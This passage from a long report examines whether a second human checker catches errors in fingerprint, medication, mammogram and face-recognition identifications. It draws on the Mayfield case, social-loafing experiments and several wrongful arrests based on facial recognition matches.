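Hiding the system's answer does not help much if the second checker follows the first. The likelihood of this depends on what the second checker knows. In an informed check, the second checker knows that a colleague has already confirmed the match. A blind check hides that verdict. An organisation can also hide that there was a first check, so that the second checker treats the case like any other.

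Few organisations hide this much, and many checks only appear to be blind. If the second person receives only confirmed matches, they know the first checker confirmed the match.

### Why a colleague's verdict carries weight

In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, the label "same" raised the acceptance of false pairs from 19% to 25%, whether people were told it came from a computer or a person. If the two checkers' errors are otherwise independent, both accept 3.6% of false pairs when neither sees such a label, 4.8% when only the second does, and 6.3% when both do. On these figures, telling the second checker the first verdict does less harm than showing both people the system's answer. But the label came from a stranger, and the verdict of a respected colleague or a supervisor could have more influence.

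Following a colleague can also be reasonable. The volunteers tested by Edakoth and colleagues confirmed 67% of genuine matches and accepted 21% of the hardest false ones, so a "yes" from one of them was about 3.2 times as likely for a genuine match as for one of those false ones. Someone who thought the odds were even should put the chance of a genuine match at about 76% after hearing it. This reasoning is good for a person who has to give a best guess. It is a mistake under a unanimity rule, because the rule already requires the first "yes", and a second checker who relies on it counts the same evidence twice.

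### The Mayfield case

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI through Interpol. The FBI laboratory identified the print as that of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), the FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May and held him for two weeks. The FBI withdrew the identification after Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud.

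The review's second chapter, *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, describes the checks. Terry Green, a supervisor in the fingerprint unit, searched databases that held the prints of more than 47 million people. The software returned up to 20 candidates from each database, and Mayfield's left index finger ranked fourth on one list. Green decided that it matched and, as was normal in the unit, did not examine the rest of that list. At that point he knew the candidate only by an identification number, not by name. The table shows who else looked at the print, roughly in order.

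| Who looked | What they already knew | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Terry Green, first examiner | The software had ranked the print fourth of 20 | Match |
| Michael Wieners, unit chief, briefly on screen | Green thought he had a match | Said it looked good |
| John Massey, formal verifier | Green had identified the print | Match |
| Wieners again, without a full examination | Green and Massey had both confirmed it | Agreed |
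| Two other examiners, informally | At least one knew of Green's identification | Noticed differences but did not finish |
| Kenneth Moses, expert appointed by the court | The FBI had identified the print | Match |

Nobody on this list is known to have made a blind check. Another unit chief also reviewed the written report, but only for its format and required contents.

The upper left of the crime-scene print did not fit Mayfield's finger. Wieners said this area had given him "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted Green's explanation that a separate touch had left it. One of the informal examiners noticed the same area and did not think a separate touch had made it, but he lacked the time to study the prints and gave them back to Green. He may have mentioned his concerns in passing. The other informal examiner found the comparison too difficult to complete in the time he had. They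 did not have to record an answer because they were not formal verifiers.

### What caused the mistake

*Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes* attributes the error mainly to the unusual similarity of the two men's prints. Green had marked 15 points of agreement with Mayfield's finger, and other examiners later used ten of the same points to identify Daoud. A search of millions of prints is good at finding such look-alikes. Ken Smith, a fingerprint examiner who spent 14 years on a certification board, told investigators he had seen 25 to 30 false identifications in that time, and that all but one came from computer searches. That figure would mean more if we knew what share of all identifications came from searches.

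The other five points did not exist on Daoud's finger. Green had apparently read them into blurred parts of the crime-scene print after seeing Mayfield's print, which the investigators call circular reasoning. The examiners also relied on tiny details that the crime-scene print was too unclear to show reliably, explained away too many differences, and gave too little weight to the poor quality of the similarities. In April, Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. The laboratory then told the FBI's counterterrorism division that it was "absolutely confident", without finding out why the Spanish police disagreed.

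Investigators disagreed about whether knowing the first verdict had contributed to the error. The FBI's panel of seven experts said this knowledge had "tainted" the later examinations, and some members thought examiners in the unit were not expected to disagree. The Office of the Inspector General found too little evidence to call the knowledge a cause. Massey refused to be interviewed and had left no record of his reasoning, but he had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding, and he did not depend on Green for work or promotion. Wieners admitted that his respect for Green and Massey had biased his review, but he was not the formal verifier.

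The office also gave weight to Moses's agreement, since a court-appointed expert had no reason to please the FBI. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Moses was independent of the FBI's laboratory but knew its answer. He later said that, after he found eight matching points, "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His mistake shows that an outsider can be fooled, but not that a blind examiner would have been. The Spanish police also knew the FBI's answer but rejected it, so an informed check can work, perhaps more easily when the checker belongs to another organisation and has its own professional reputation to protect.

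The unit's general record is more worrying than what is known about Massey. Examiners told the office that a second examiner hardly ever declined to verify an identification. Wieners had not had to settle any such dispute since becoming unit chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. In blind tests by Ulery and colleagues, second examiners reproduced only 87% of correct identifications. At that rate, they would decline to verify about 130 of every thousand. Casework may include easier prints than the tests, so the expected number could be much lower, but it is unlikely to be zero.

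Some refusals may also have gone unrecorded. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) explains that examiners could choose their own verifiers and consult them. If a verifier declined, a supervisor could pick another without recording the refusal, so a file with two confirmations could have left out an earlier refusal.

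### What the FBI changed

By 2011, supervisors chose the verifiers, who had to work from unmarked photographs and document their own examination. These rules make it harder to sign without looking. But the ordinary verifier still received the first examiner's notes and knew the conclusion, so the check was still informed.

The laboratory added blind checks where it considered the risk highest, mainly in cases where examiners had reached a conclusion about only one print. If that conclusion is an identification, as with Mayfield, the print gets both an ordinary check and a blind one. The blind checker isn't told the first examiner's conclusion and comes from a different team, to reduce the chance that they have overheard discussion of the case. They work from photographs because images from the search screen would reveal that the database had proposed the match.

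The FBI also has examiners blindly check some single prints that the first examiner excluded or found inconclusive. It does this to stop blind checkers from assuming that every print they receive is an identification, although rechecking an exclusion does not itself protect anyone from a false match. Examiners told the inspectors that they could not guess the first conclusion.

An internal FBI review team had proposed a more elaborate system. Every report would include a blind check with decoy prints, and up to 10% of the packages would contain difficult non-matches. Wieners and several examiners tried to assemble realistic decoys, but it was difficult and took too long. Even if they had succeeded, a checker who knew that at least 90% of packages contained an identification could usually have guessed the first verdict. Hiding that verdict properly requires many more non-matches, and therefore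 more work.

The inspectors saw signs that the culture had changed. Every examiner they interviewed had been involved in at least a few disagreements and felt free to disagree. That is encouraging, but it relies on examiners' accounts of their own workplace. The fingerprint units had only begun to collect examples of disagreement, so there was no good measure of how often a blind check changed the result.

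### The Miami-Dade experiment

The largest experiment on informed fingerprint checks comes from the Miami-Dade police in Florida. *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* (Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, 2014) gave 109 examiners up to 60 crime-scene-style prints each to compare with the prints of known people. The examiners made 42 false identifications. Some of the answers then went to other examiners for checking. One group saw a single earlier identification, and another saw an identification that a second examiner had supposedly verified. Some examiners also unknowingly received prints they had judged themselves.

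| What examiners did in the checking phase | One earlier verdict shown | Two earlier verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with someone else's correct identification | 487 of 517 (94%) | 178 of 244 (73%) |
| Agreed with someone else's false identification | 0 of 15 | 3 of 85 (4%) |
| Agreed with a correct identification after earlier finding the print inconclusive | 69 of 172 (40%) | 15 of 55 (27%) |
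| Agreed with their own false identification | 5 of 16 (31%) | 1 of 1 |

The study had no blind group. Even its "unbiased" checkers knew that someone had identified the print, so the experiment compares checkers who knew of one verdict with checkers who knew of two. It cannot show the effect of hiding the verdict.

The figures for false identifications are less reassuring than they look, because most of these errors were probably easy to catch. Pacheco and colleagues thought that 35 of the original 42 were clerical, such as writing down the left index finger instead of the right. A checker should quickly notice that the wrong finger is listed, but a look-alike print such as Mayfield's is much harder to reject. The difference between 0 of 15 and 3 of 85 is also too small to mean anything. If the true rate were 3.5% in both groups, 15 checks would produce no errors more than half the time.

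When the identification was correct, examiners who saw two earlier verdicts agreed much less often than those who saw one, which is the opposite of deference. Most of the extra refusals were "inconclusive" answers. Perhaps examiners took the request for a second verification as a sign that the case was disputed, or that the researchers had set a trap. The two groups also checked different sets of prints, which had similar average difficulty ratings but may have differed in other ways. Glenn Langenburg and colleagues had found a similar effect in a 2009 experiment, in which fingerprint experts who saw another examiner's conclusion gave fewer definite answers, and fewer wrong ones, than experts who did not. Novices were more easily led into mistakes. Examiners who know they are in an experiment may be more suspicious than in a busy laboratory.

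The clearest hint of influence is in the third row of the table, where 40% of examiners who had been unable to reach a conclusion about a print agreed when they later saw a correct identification of it. Some may have trusted the other examiner. But they also had less searching to do, because the form named the person and the finger, whereas in the first phase they had compared each print with three people's fingers and palms. An informed check saves this work and can help a second examiner see a genuine match they would otherwise have missed.

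The last row supports using a different person for the second check. Examiners repeated nearly a third of their own false identifications, even when they thought they were checking someone else's, while other examiners repeated none of the 15 they saw. The numbers are small and the prints were different, but a gap this large would be fairly unusual by chance.

### Double checks in hospitals

Hospitals have far more experience with two-person checks than police forces do. Many require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it, and either nurse can stop a wrong dose. This works like a unanimity rule, except that the mistake may be in the drug, dose or preparation rather than in an identification.

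In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of them and explained in detail that the two nurses must work independently, without telling each other what they expected to find. Nurses completed a double check for 93.5% of these doses, but did so independently for only 36 of them, or 1%. In nearly all the other checks, the first nurse had told the second something about the medicine, such as its name or dose, which a count of signatures would not have shown.

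These checks had no clear benefit. Nurses made about 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without one, counting every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. After adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and working conditions, the results were consistent with anything from a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error to an increase of about a fifth. There were too few independent checks to tell whether those worked better. The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, which would cost the hospital about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

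For other medicines, the double check was optional, and nurses chose to do one for about a quarter of doses. Errors were less common when they did, at 29 per 100 doses compared with 37. These checks were hardly ever independent either, so an informed check may still help when someone has a reason to ask for it. Less experienced nurses asked more often, perhaps because they were unsure. However, the checks were not assigned at random, so the checked doses may have differed in other ways.

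Trials in simulated hospital rooms have found clearer benefits. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) tested 43 pairs of nurses with planted mistakes. Double-checking raised detection of a wrong vial from 54% to 100%, but detection of a wrong dose only from 9% to 33%, according to a table in ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*. The improvement for doses is based on just nine pairs who noticed the mistake, so it could be chance.

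The type of mistake probably explains much of the difference. Anyone who reads the label can notice a wrong vial, but finding a wrong dose may require a fresh calculation. A second nurse who starts from the first nurse's figures can repeat the mistake. A look-alike match is more like the wrong dose than the wrong vial, because a quick look tends to confirm it. The nurses in the simulation also had fewer distractions than nurses on a working ward.

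*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a review of earlier research, found too little evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm. According to the summary by Zhao, Liu and colleagues in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (2026), only three of the studies were of good quality. One found fewer errors with double checks, another found no association, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the policy. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, that this mainly shows a shortage of good research. That is fair, but a shortage of evidence is also a weak reason to require double checks everywhere.

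A randomised trial from March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, tested independent checks directly. It involved 82 nurses from two children's hospitals and 640 opportunities to detect a planted error. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors. Independent double checks caught 77.7% but took about five minutes longer per set of medicines.

The second check helped, but much less than an independent one should. If each nurse misses 33.7% of errors, two whose mistakes are unrelated should both miss about 11%, but these pairs missed 22%. In the formula from the section on independence, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, the nuclear handbook's "high" level. The first checker also seemed to try less hard when a second would follow, so a tendency to miss the same errors may not explain the whole shortfall. Only experienced nurses benefited, with their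 detection rate rising from 63% to 83%. For nurses with less than five years of experience, the rate was 73% with single checks and 67% with double checks, a difference that could be due to chance. Keeping the two checks separate therefore does not guarantee that the second will add much.

Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies, ten of which examined why nurses skip or weaken these checks. The reasons included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and having no colleague free. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior's work. Most of these problems could affect a police control room too. A stricter written rule would not solve them, since the Sydney policy already explicitly required independence.

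### Two readers for one mammogram

Breast screening offers a more direct comparison of blind and informed checks. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. From 2009 to 2011, a Dutch programme alternated each month between blind second readings and readings in which the second radiologist knew the first one's opinion. With blind readings, radiologists found more cancers but also sent more women for further tests.

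In screening, a suspicion raised by either radiologist can lead to further tests, whereas a unanimity rule for identifications needs a "yes" from both checkers. Blind readers are freer to disagree, which produces more alarms in screening but more refusals in identification. Blind checks should therefore stop more false matches but also reject more genuine ones. Two-person rules already involve this trade-off, but an organisation that introduces blind checks should expect more disagreements and plan for them.

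### Revealing information in stages

A second checker does eventually need some of the information that could mislead them. They cannot compare a print with a suspect's finger without seeing the finger, and the first examiner's notes may point out a distortion they missed. Forensic scientists therefore recommend revealing information in stages, an approach often called sequential unmasking. For a search of old footage, it might work like this:

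1. The checker sees only the image from the footage, and records which features are clear enough to use.
2. The checker sees the candidate's photograph, compares the two, and records a decision and how sure they are.
3. The checker learns the system's score and the first checker's decision.
4. The checker may change their answer, but the record keeps the original and the reason for the change.

The FBI adopted the first of these stages after the Mayfield case. Its examiners must now finish and document their analysis of a crime-scene print before they look at any known print. If they notice something new during the comparison, they mark it on a second photograph, so a reviewer can see what they found before and after looking at the known print.

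Six of Green's 15 points were among the features he had marked for the database search, before he saw Mayfield's print. Seeing that print led him to change his reading of four of them, for example from a ridge that splits to a ridge that ends. Comparison with Daoud's finger shows that three of these changes replaced a correct reading with a wrong one, and the fourth corrected a mistake. Banning such changes would also have prevented the correction, which is a good reason to allow them but record them.

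Staged disclosure makes every analysis take longer, including those for searches that find nobody. The inspectors had suggested allowing a quick preliminary comparison in database searches before examiners completed the paperwork, but the FBI made no such exception. Someone also has to prepare the material and decide what each checker may see, which is difficult in an office with only two trained people. The organisation must also decide whether a checker's first or revised answer counts, as it must when it hides the system's answer.

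The time and work that a blind second check adds depend greatly on the kind of search. With old footage, a day's delay often does little harm, so the second checker can work through the stages in full. A live alert leaves no time for this, but the system could send it to both people at once and hide each answer until both have replied. That need not take longer than asking one after the other. The second person would also have to judge alerts that the first rejects, but the Western Australian vans produced only about three alerts per deployment, so the extra work would have been small.

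## Shared responsibility: whether two people each check less

Two people who check the same identification may each be less careful because they know that someone else is checking it too, an effect psychologists call social loafing. Hiding the first checker's answer keeps the second from deferring to it, but may not prevent loafing, because the second checker still knows that there is a first. Loafing can also affect the first checker, who has no colleague's answer to defer to but knows that a second check will follow.

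Simply Psychology's *Social Loafing in Psychology* describes a classic experiment in which blindfolded people pulled a rope, believing that others were pulling behind them. The others only made the sounds of effort. People who thought they had one partner pulled with about 90% of the force they used alone, and those who thought they had five pulled with 85%.

The effect extends to watching a screen. In *Automation*, a 1998 report to NASA, Skitka cites an experiment in which people looking for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. The presence of others can also make people try harder, especially at simple tasks, so the effect of a second checker on the first is hard to predict without testing.

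### A crew with a fallible assistant

Skitka's experiment tested whether a second person protects against automation bias. In it, 144 students used a simple flight simulator, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges, and an automated aid prompted them when they had to press a button. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the map and gauges were always correct. Six of the aid's instructions contradicted the map or gauges, and it failed to announce six other events that needed a response.

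On average, people followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure, as Skitka (2000) also reports in *Automation bias and errors*. If each pair had worked like two independent checkers, either of whom could stop a wrong instruction, pairs would have followed fewer than two of the six on average. An experiment of this size would very probably have detected such a large benefit, but could have missed a small one.

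Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction, which made no difference. Training that told people they must check each instruction didn't help either. Only training about automation bias and the errors it causes helped. People who received it followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training and 3.31 after training that told them to verify. They still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions, and they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. Article 14(5) is also an order to verify, so a deployer that just passes it on to staff should not expect much improvement.

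But the pairs worked quite differently from two people checking a face match. Only the "pilot" pressed the buttons, while the "co-pilot" helped watch the instruments and worked through 75 multiplication problems. A co-pilot who noticed a wrong instruction had to speak up before the pilot acted, whereas under a unanimity rule, a checker who does nothing blocks the action.

### Counting the checks

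Skitka did not measure how much each person checked, so the pairs may have loafed or failed to help each other for some other reason. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, measured this directly. They had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. One of the three jobs was to check an automatic controller's 144 diagnoses by opening two readings for each. Some people did this alone. Others believed that the person at the next desk was checking the same diagnoses and that only the pair's joint result would count.

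People working alone fully checked 112 diagnoses on average, while those with a partner each checked 85, a quarter fewer. Together, the two members of a pair covered 125, not significantly more than one person alone. Two people working independently would have covered about 137 if each had checked as much as a solo worker, so loafing seems to have removed roughly half of the expected gain. The experiment was small and could have missed a real advantage for pairs.

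People with partners rated their motivation about as highly as solo workers did. A supervisor could not have found the loafers by asking them.

Cymek tested a remedy on a similar task in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team result found 25% fewer of the automation's failures than people working alone. Pairs did no better than individuals, even when both members' finds were combined. Another group shared the task but expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment. They checked about as much as people working alone, and their pairs did better than individuals.

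A loss of 25% could undo most of the benefit of a second face checker. Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers caught 79% of the hardest false matches. If sharing the job reduced that by a quarter, each person would catch 59%, and two people with independent errors would both accept 17% of those matches instead of 4.4%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.22, as in the earlier example of easy and hard pairs, both would accept 22%, slightly more than the 21% that one attentive person would accept alone. These figures apply a result from a simulated chemical plant to face checking, so they only illustrate how loafing and correlated errors can combine.

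### Searching images one after the other

The two people in the chemical plant worked at the same time. Two people checking a match often work in turn, and pairs have done better in experiments that imitate this.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarises two experiments that Cymek and Manzey published in 2022. Participants again had three jobs at once, including a quality check that two people made in sequence. When the second person could not see the first one's ratings, neither loafed. A second person who could see the ratings of a highly reliable partner checked much less and found fewer defects, and did not put the saved effort into the other jobs. Pairs still found more defects than individuals in both experiments.

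The 2024 study removed the other jobs and had people only search for the letter E in 320 simulated mammograms. Visual noise and similar-looking Fs made the E hard to find, and only one image in ten contained one. The images stayed blurred except inside a small window that people moved with the mouse, so the computer could record how much of each image they looked at and for how long.

In the blind experiment, 20 people worked alone and 40 believed they had a partner who could not see their marks. Those with partners searched as thoroughly and for as long as those without. Solo inspectors found 40% of the targets, while pairs found 71%, counting a target as found if either member marked it. This resembles a unanimity rule for accepting a match, because one person who notices a problem is enough to reject it. Pairs also marked more harmless spots, averaging 3.0 across the 320 images compared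 with 1.6 for solo inspectors. In face checking, the equivalent error is rejecting more genuine matches.

The pairs did slightly better than two independent people with the solo detection rate, who would have found about 64% of the targets. This doesn't show that partners were unusually good at covering for each other, because each inspector in a pair also found somewhat more than solo inspectors did. First inspectors found 50% and second inspectors 46%, although the differences from the solo rate could be chance. Two independent people with those rates would find about 73%, so the pairs came very close to full independence, unlike the nurses in the hospital trial.

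In the informed experiment, which had 57 participants, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner but were actually scripted. The marks showed every target in the first three-quarters of the session and none in the last quarter, to imitate a good colleague who becomes tired or distracted.

Second inspectors spent an average of 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for solo inspectors. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant. Second inspectors may have made slightly less effort, or first inspectors may have tried harder because someone would see their marks. In the last quarter, second inspectors found 34% of the targets and solo inspectors 36%, while pairs found 67%. Second inspectors also marked an average of only 0.4 harmless spots, compared with 3.8 for first inspectors, so they seem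 to have been reluctant to add their own marks.

The 67% may be too favourable to informed checks. The pairs existed only in the analysis, which combined the finds of real first inspectors with those of second inspectors who had followed the script. The marks also stopped completely in the last quarter, which may have alerted some people. Second inspectors then searched slightly more of each image, while the others searched less. A first checker who accepts one look-alike among many genuine matches gives the second no such warning.

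### Looking without attention

Time spent on an image may be a poor guide to effort. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students inspect pictures of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot that had supposedly marked the defects. The marks covered about 95% of the defects. Both groups searched almost all of each board and said they had worked hard. But of the five defects the robot missed, people working after it found an average of 3.3, while people working alone found 4.2. The researchers suspect that those working after the robot kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it uncovered.

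A face checker could likewise keep both pictures open for half a minute without really comparing them. The experiment also suggests that people can rely on a reliable system as they would on a colleague who shares the job. If so, both human checkers may already be making less effort before either thinks about the other. In a companion experiment by Skitka, people who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions. The correlation was 0.66 among 39 people, although some may have come to feel this way only afterwards, to explain what they had done.

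### Why the results differ

The table compares the experiments by the features that might explain when people loaf.

| Experiment | How the two worked | Other jobs at the same time | Each person's checking, compared with working alone | Pairs better than one person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, 1998 | Together, with unequal roles | Yes | Not measured | No |
| Cymek and colleagues, 2016 | At the same time, blind | Yes | A quarter less | Not clearly |
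| *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, team result only | At the same time | Yes | Less | No |
| *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, individual feedback expected | At the same time | Yes | About the same | Yes |
| Cymek and Manzey, 2022 | In turn, blind | Yes | About the same | Yes |
| Cymek and Manzey, 2022 | In turn, informed | Yes | Much less for the second person | Yes |
| Cymek, 2024 | In turn, blind | No | About the same | Yes |
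| Cymek, 2024 | In turn, informed | No | No clear difference | Yes |

Blind checks do not always prevent loafing. In the 2016 experiment, the partners sat behind partitions, could not talk and would not have learned of any failure the other found, but they still checked less. Competing work can't fully explain loafing either, because the blind pairs in 2022 had three jobs and did not loaf. It may still explain why seeing a reliable partner's answers sharply reduced the second person's effort in 2022 but did not clearly reduce it in 2024.

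The difficulty of the task probably matters too. One diligent person could check every diagnosis in the chemical plant, which made a partner's check largely redundant. Solo inspectors missed most of the hidden letters, so a second inspector had plenty left to find. Earlier research that Cymek cites found that people loaf more when their partner performs well, when their contributions duplicate each other and when nobody can tell who did what. But the chemical plant and hidden-letter experiments differed in several ways at once, so we can't tell from them how much each feature contributed.

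An analyst who examines old footage with no other duties is in a similar position to the image inspectors of 2024. A blind second check there will probably get close to full effort, provided the analyst realises how hard the comparison is. A live control room is more like the chemical plant, because nearly every alert may be correct and the staff have other things to watch. Sending a live alert to both checkers at once and hiding their answers would limit deference, but it would also recreate the arrangement in which people checked a quarter less. Face checkers must answer every alert, whereas people in the plant could let a diagnosis pass without doing anything, but face checkers can still click an answer without comparing the faces.

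Direct evidence from faces is more reassuring. *Wisdom of the Social Versus Non-social Crowd in Face Identification* (Jeckeln, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) compared pairs who judged faces together with the averaged answers of two people who had worked alone. The two methods were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than individuals. If collaboration had made people much less careful, the pairs who judged together should have done worse than the averaged pairs, unless discussion made up for it.

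Those pairs, however, had no system's answer to rely on. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023), people predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with an algorithm's prediction on the screen. Groups of two or three, who had to agree in an online chat, followed 68% of the wrong predictions, while individuals followed 53%. Groups also followed more of the correct ones, so overall accuracy was about the same. When members disagreed, some groups let the algorithm's prediction decide. The groups' greater reliance on the algorithm is another reason to have both checkers record an answer before they talk, though it may not be loafing.

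### Feedback for each person

The people in the 2018 experiment who expected individual feedback would not receive it until the session was over, so learning from their mistakes cannot explain why they worked harder. Expecting someone to see their individual results seems to have been enough to increase their effort.

Being visible to a colleague may have a similar effect. In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026), people learning to program with an AI assistant felt more responsible for understanding its suggestions when they worked with a human partner, especially when the two shared the assistant. They also used less AI-generated code. But the comparison did not measure how many of the assistant's errors people caught.

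If the second checker can see the first one's answer, the first might be more careful, but the second is more likely to defer to it. Feedback from a supervisor avoids this trade-off, because the supervisor can see both answers without the checkers seeing each other's.

To give such feedback, an organisation has to keep both checkers' answers, including those on matches that only one of them accepted. The pair's joint result can hide one checker's carelessness. If one approves everything and the other catches most false matches, the pair has a good record only while the careful checker is working. The organisation also needs some cases whose true answer it knows.

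The feedback should give separate figures for false matches stopped and genuine ones confirmed, because a checker who approves every alert can still score well on overall accuracy. Time on screen is less useful, because people who appeared to search the circuit boards thoroughly still missed defects. It is uncertain how long the benefit would last, because a single laboratory session cannot show whether people still make the effort after months of feedback without consequences.

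## Authority to stop: what happened when identifications were acted on

The fourth premise is that a doubt from either checker stops the action, because even two attentive checkers protect nobody if the organisation overrides their objections. In some known wrongful arrests, police went ahead despite evidence against the match, and in others nobody looked for any. In London, police added a second check as a safeguard, but it became another way to approve a stop.

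### Confirmation and corroboration

A second person who compares the same two pictures can agree that they match, but corroborating the identification takes separate evidence, such as a payroll record or the name on a bank card.

Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, went to jail based only on a detective's confirmation of a face recognition match. In 2021, someone on an email list for police and private investigators ran a picture of a bank fraud suspect through face recognition and sent back her name. *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology* (2026), a Davis Vanguard article relaying a report by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes how a Maryland detective then applied for a warrant, stating that a comparison of the suspect's picture with an older photograph of Williams had confirmed the match. Williams had never been to Maryland.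 The software had picked her because she resembled the suspect, so a person who looked for a resemblance was likely to find one.

An outside record can add much more than a second checker, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the chance that a match is genuine starts at 50%. With the error rates of the untrained volunteers tested by Edakoth and colleagues, one checker's "yes" raises it to about 76%. If the second checker's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, another "yes" raises it only to about 81%. Suppose an employer's record then puts the person at work at the time of the crime. If two in five innocent people could produce such a record, but only one in a hundred guilty people could, the chance falls to about 10%. The figures for the record are invented, but a reliable alibi would outweigh both checkers' comparisons on almost any plausible figures.

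### Reno: a doubt that led to an arrest

In September 2023, face recognition at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, matched a customer, Jason Killinger, with a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on its property. Security staff stopped Killinger, and a rookie police officer, Richard Jager, responded. Killinger was carrying several identity documents, including a driving licence with his photograph and a different name from the banned man's.

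According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, Jager phoned a supervisor, Sergeant Carl DeSantis, about the conflict between the documents and the match. The lawsuit alleges that DeSantis told Jager to arrest Killinger so that the police could identify him by his fingerprints. Killinger spent several hours in handcuffs.

A superior overruled Jager's doubts, but Jager also suggested that Killinger might have conspired with someone at the state's motor vehicle department to get a licence in another name. Once Jager took the match as settled, a genuine licence looked like part of a larger fraud. The FBI's examiners had reasoned in much the same way when they explained away the part of the print that did not fit Brandon Mayfield.

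DeSantis had the authority to stop the arrest but was relying only on a phone call. Jager had the licence in hand but was new to the job, and he testified that his department customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses. The software had reportedly rated the match 100% certain, and the department had no face recognition policy that might have led him to doubt that figure.

The casino's guards had better reason to distrust the facial recognition system. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports a former guard's sworn declaration that up to half of the alerts during his shifts were false, including some with similarity scores of 100% for two people who looked nothing alike. The casino's security director put the rate at about 10%. Even at that rate, a valid licence in another name should have been enough to let Killinger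 go.

An attorney in the city prosecutor's office eventually hesitated, unable to confirm that Killinger was the banned man, and passed the case to a detective, Monique Sheahan. She watched police video of the banned man and saw that he was not Killinger. Court records show that she was then ordered not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful. The order came too late to affect Killinger's arrest, but suppressing such reports makes it harder for later officers to learn that the casino's matches can be wrong.

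Jager testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened, because a face recognition match required corroboration and he had none. The casino has settled with Killinger, whose lawyers have asked the judge to hold the city liable without a jury trial.

### Fargo: several people, one source of evidence

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, accused Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, of committing bank fraud there, though she had never been to the state. A camera had filmed a woman using a fake military identity card to withdraw large sums. According to Lipps's lawsuit, described in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, Clearview AI facial recognition software licensed by the neighbouring West Fargo police matched her to the woman. Fargo detective Lucas Heck then sought a warrant.

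The Fargo police seem to have added only more face comparisons to the facial recognition match. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that the officer in charge compared the footage with Lipps's driving licence photograph and social media accounts. Prosecutors then decided there was enough evidence to charge her. US marshals arrested her in July 2025, and she remained in custody until Christmas Eve. By then she had lost her house, her car and her dog.

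The West Fargo police, the Fargo detective and the prosecutors all had a part in the case before the arrest, but none is known to have checked where Lipps was on the day of the fraud. Her defence lawyer asked for her bank records, which showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time. Fargo's police chief later told reporters that prosecutors had found probable cause, but the prosecutors were judging a file that the police had built on the match. Each office could assume that another had done the checking, much as people who share a monitoring job sometimes check less.

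Her lawyers also say that Lipps did not look like the woman in the video, though they have an interest in saying so. If they are right, a competent checker might have stopped the case without bank records.

### Jacksonville: two false matches from one sheriff's office

In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car in a grocery store car park and later learned it was stolen. Investigators ran the seller's face through facial recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match". Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and his time cards showed he was at work during the sale. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that he spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges. He told a local television station that he had lost his job,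 house and custody of two of his children.

The sheriff's office denies that face recognition decided the matter. The only other investigative step Reason could identify was a photo line-up, which investigators showed to the witness and the witness's brother.

An investigator at the same office had earlier run the search that led to Robert Dillon's arrest. In November 2023, a man tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's in nearby Jacksonville Beach. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) recounts from the lawsuit that the responding officer photographed the security footage on the screen with a mobile phone instead of taking a copy. A search with those pictures returned Dillon, who lived about 300 miles away, at a supposed confidence of 93%.

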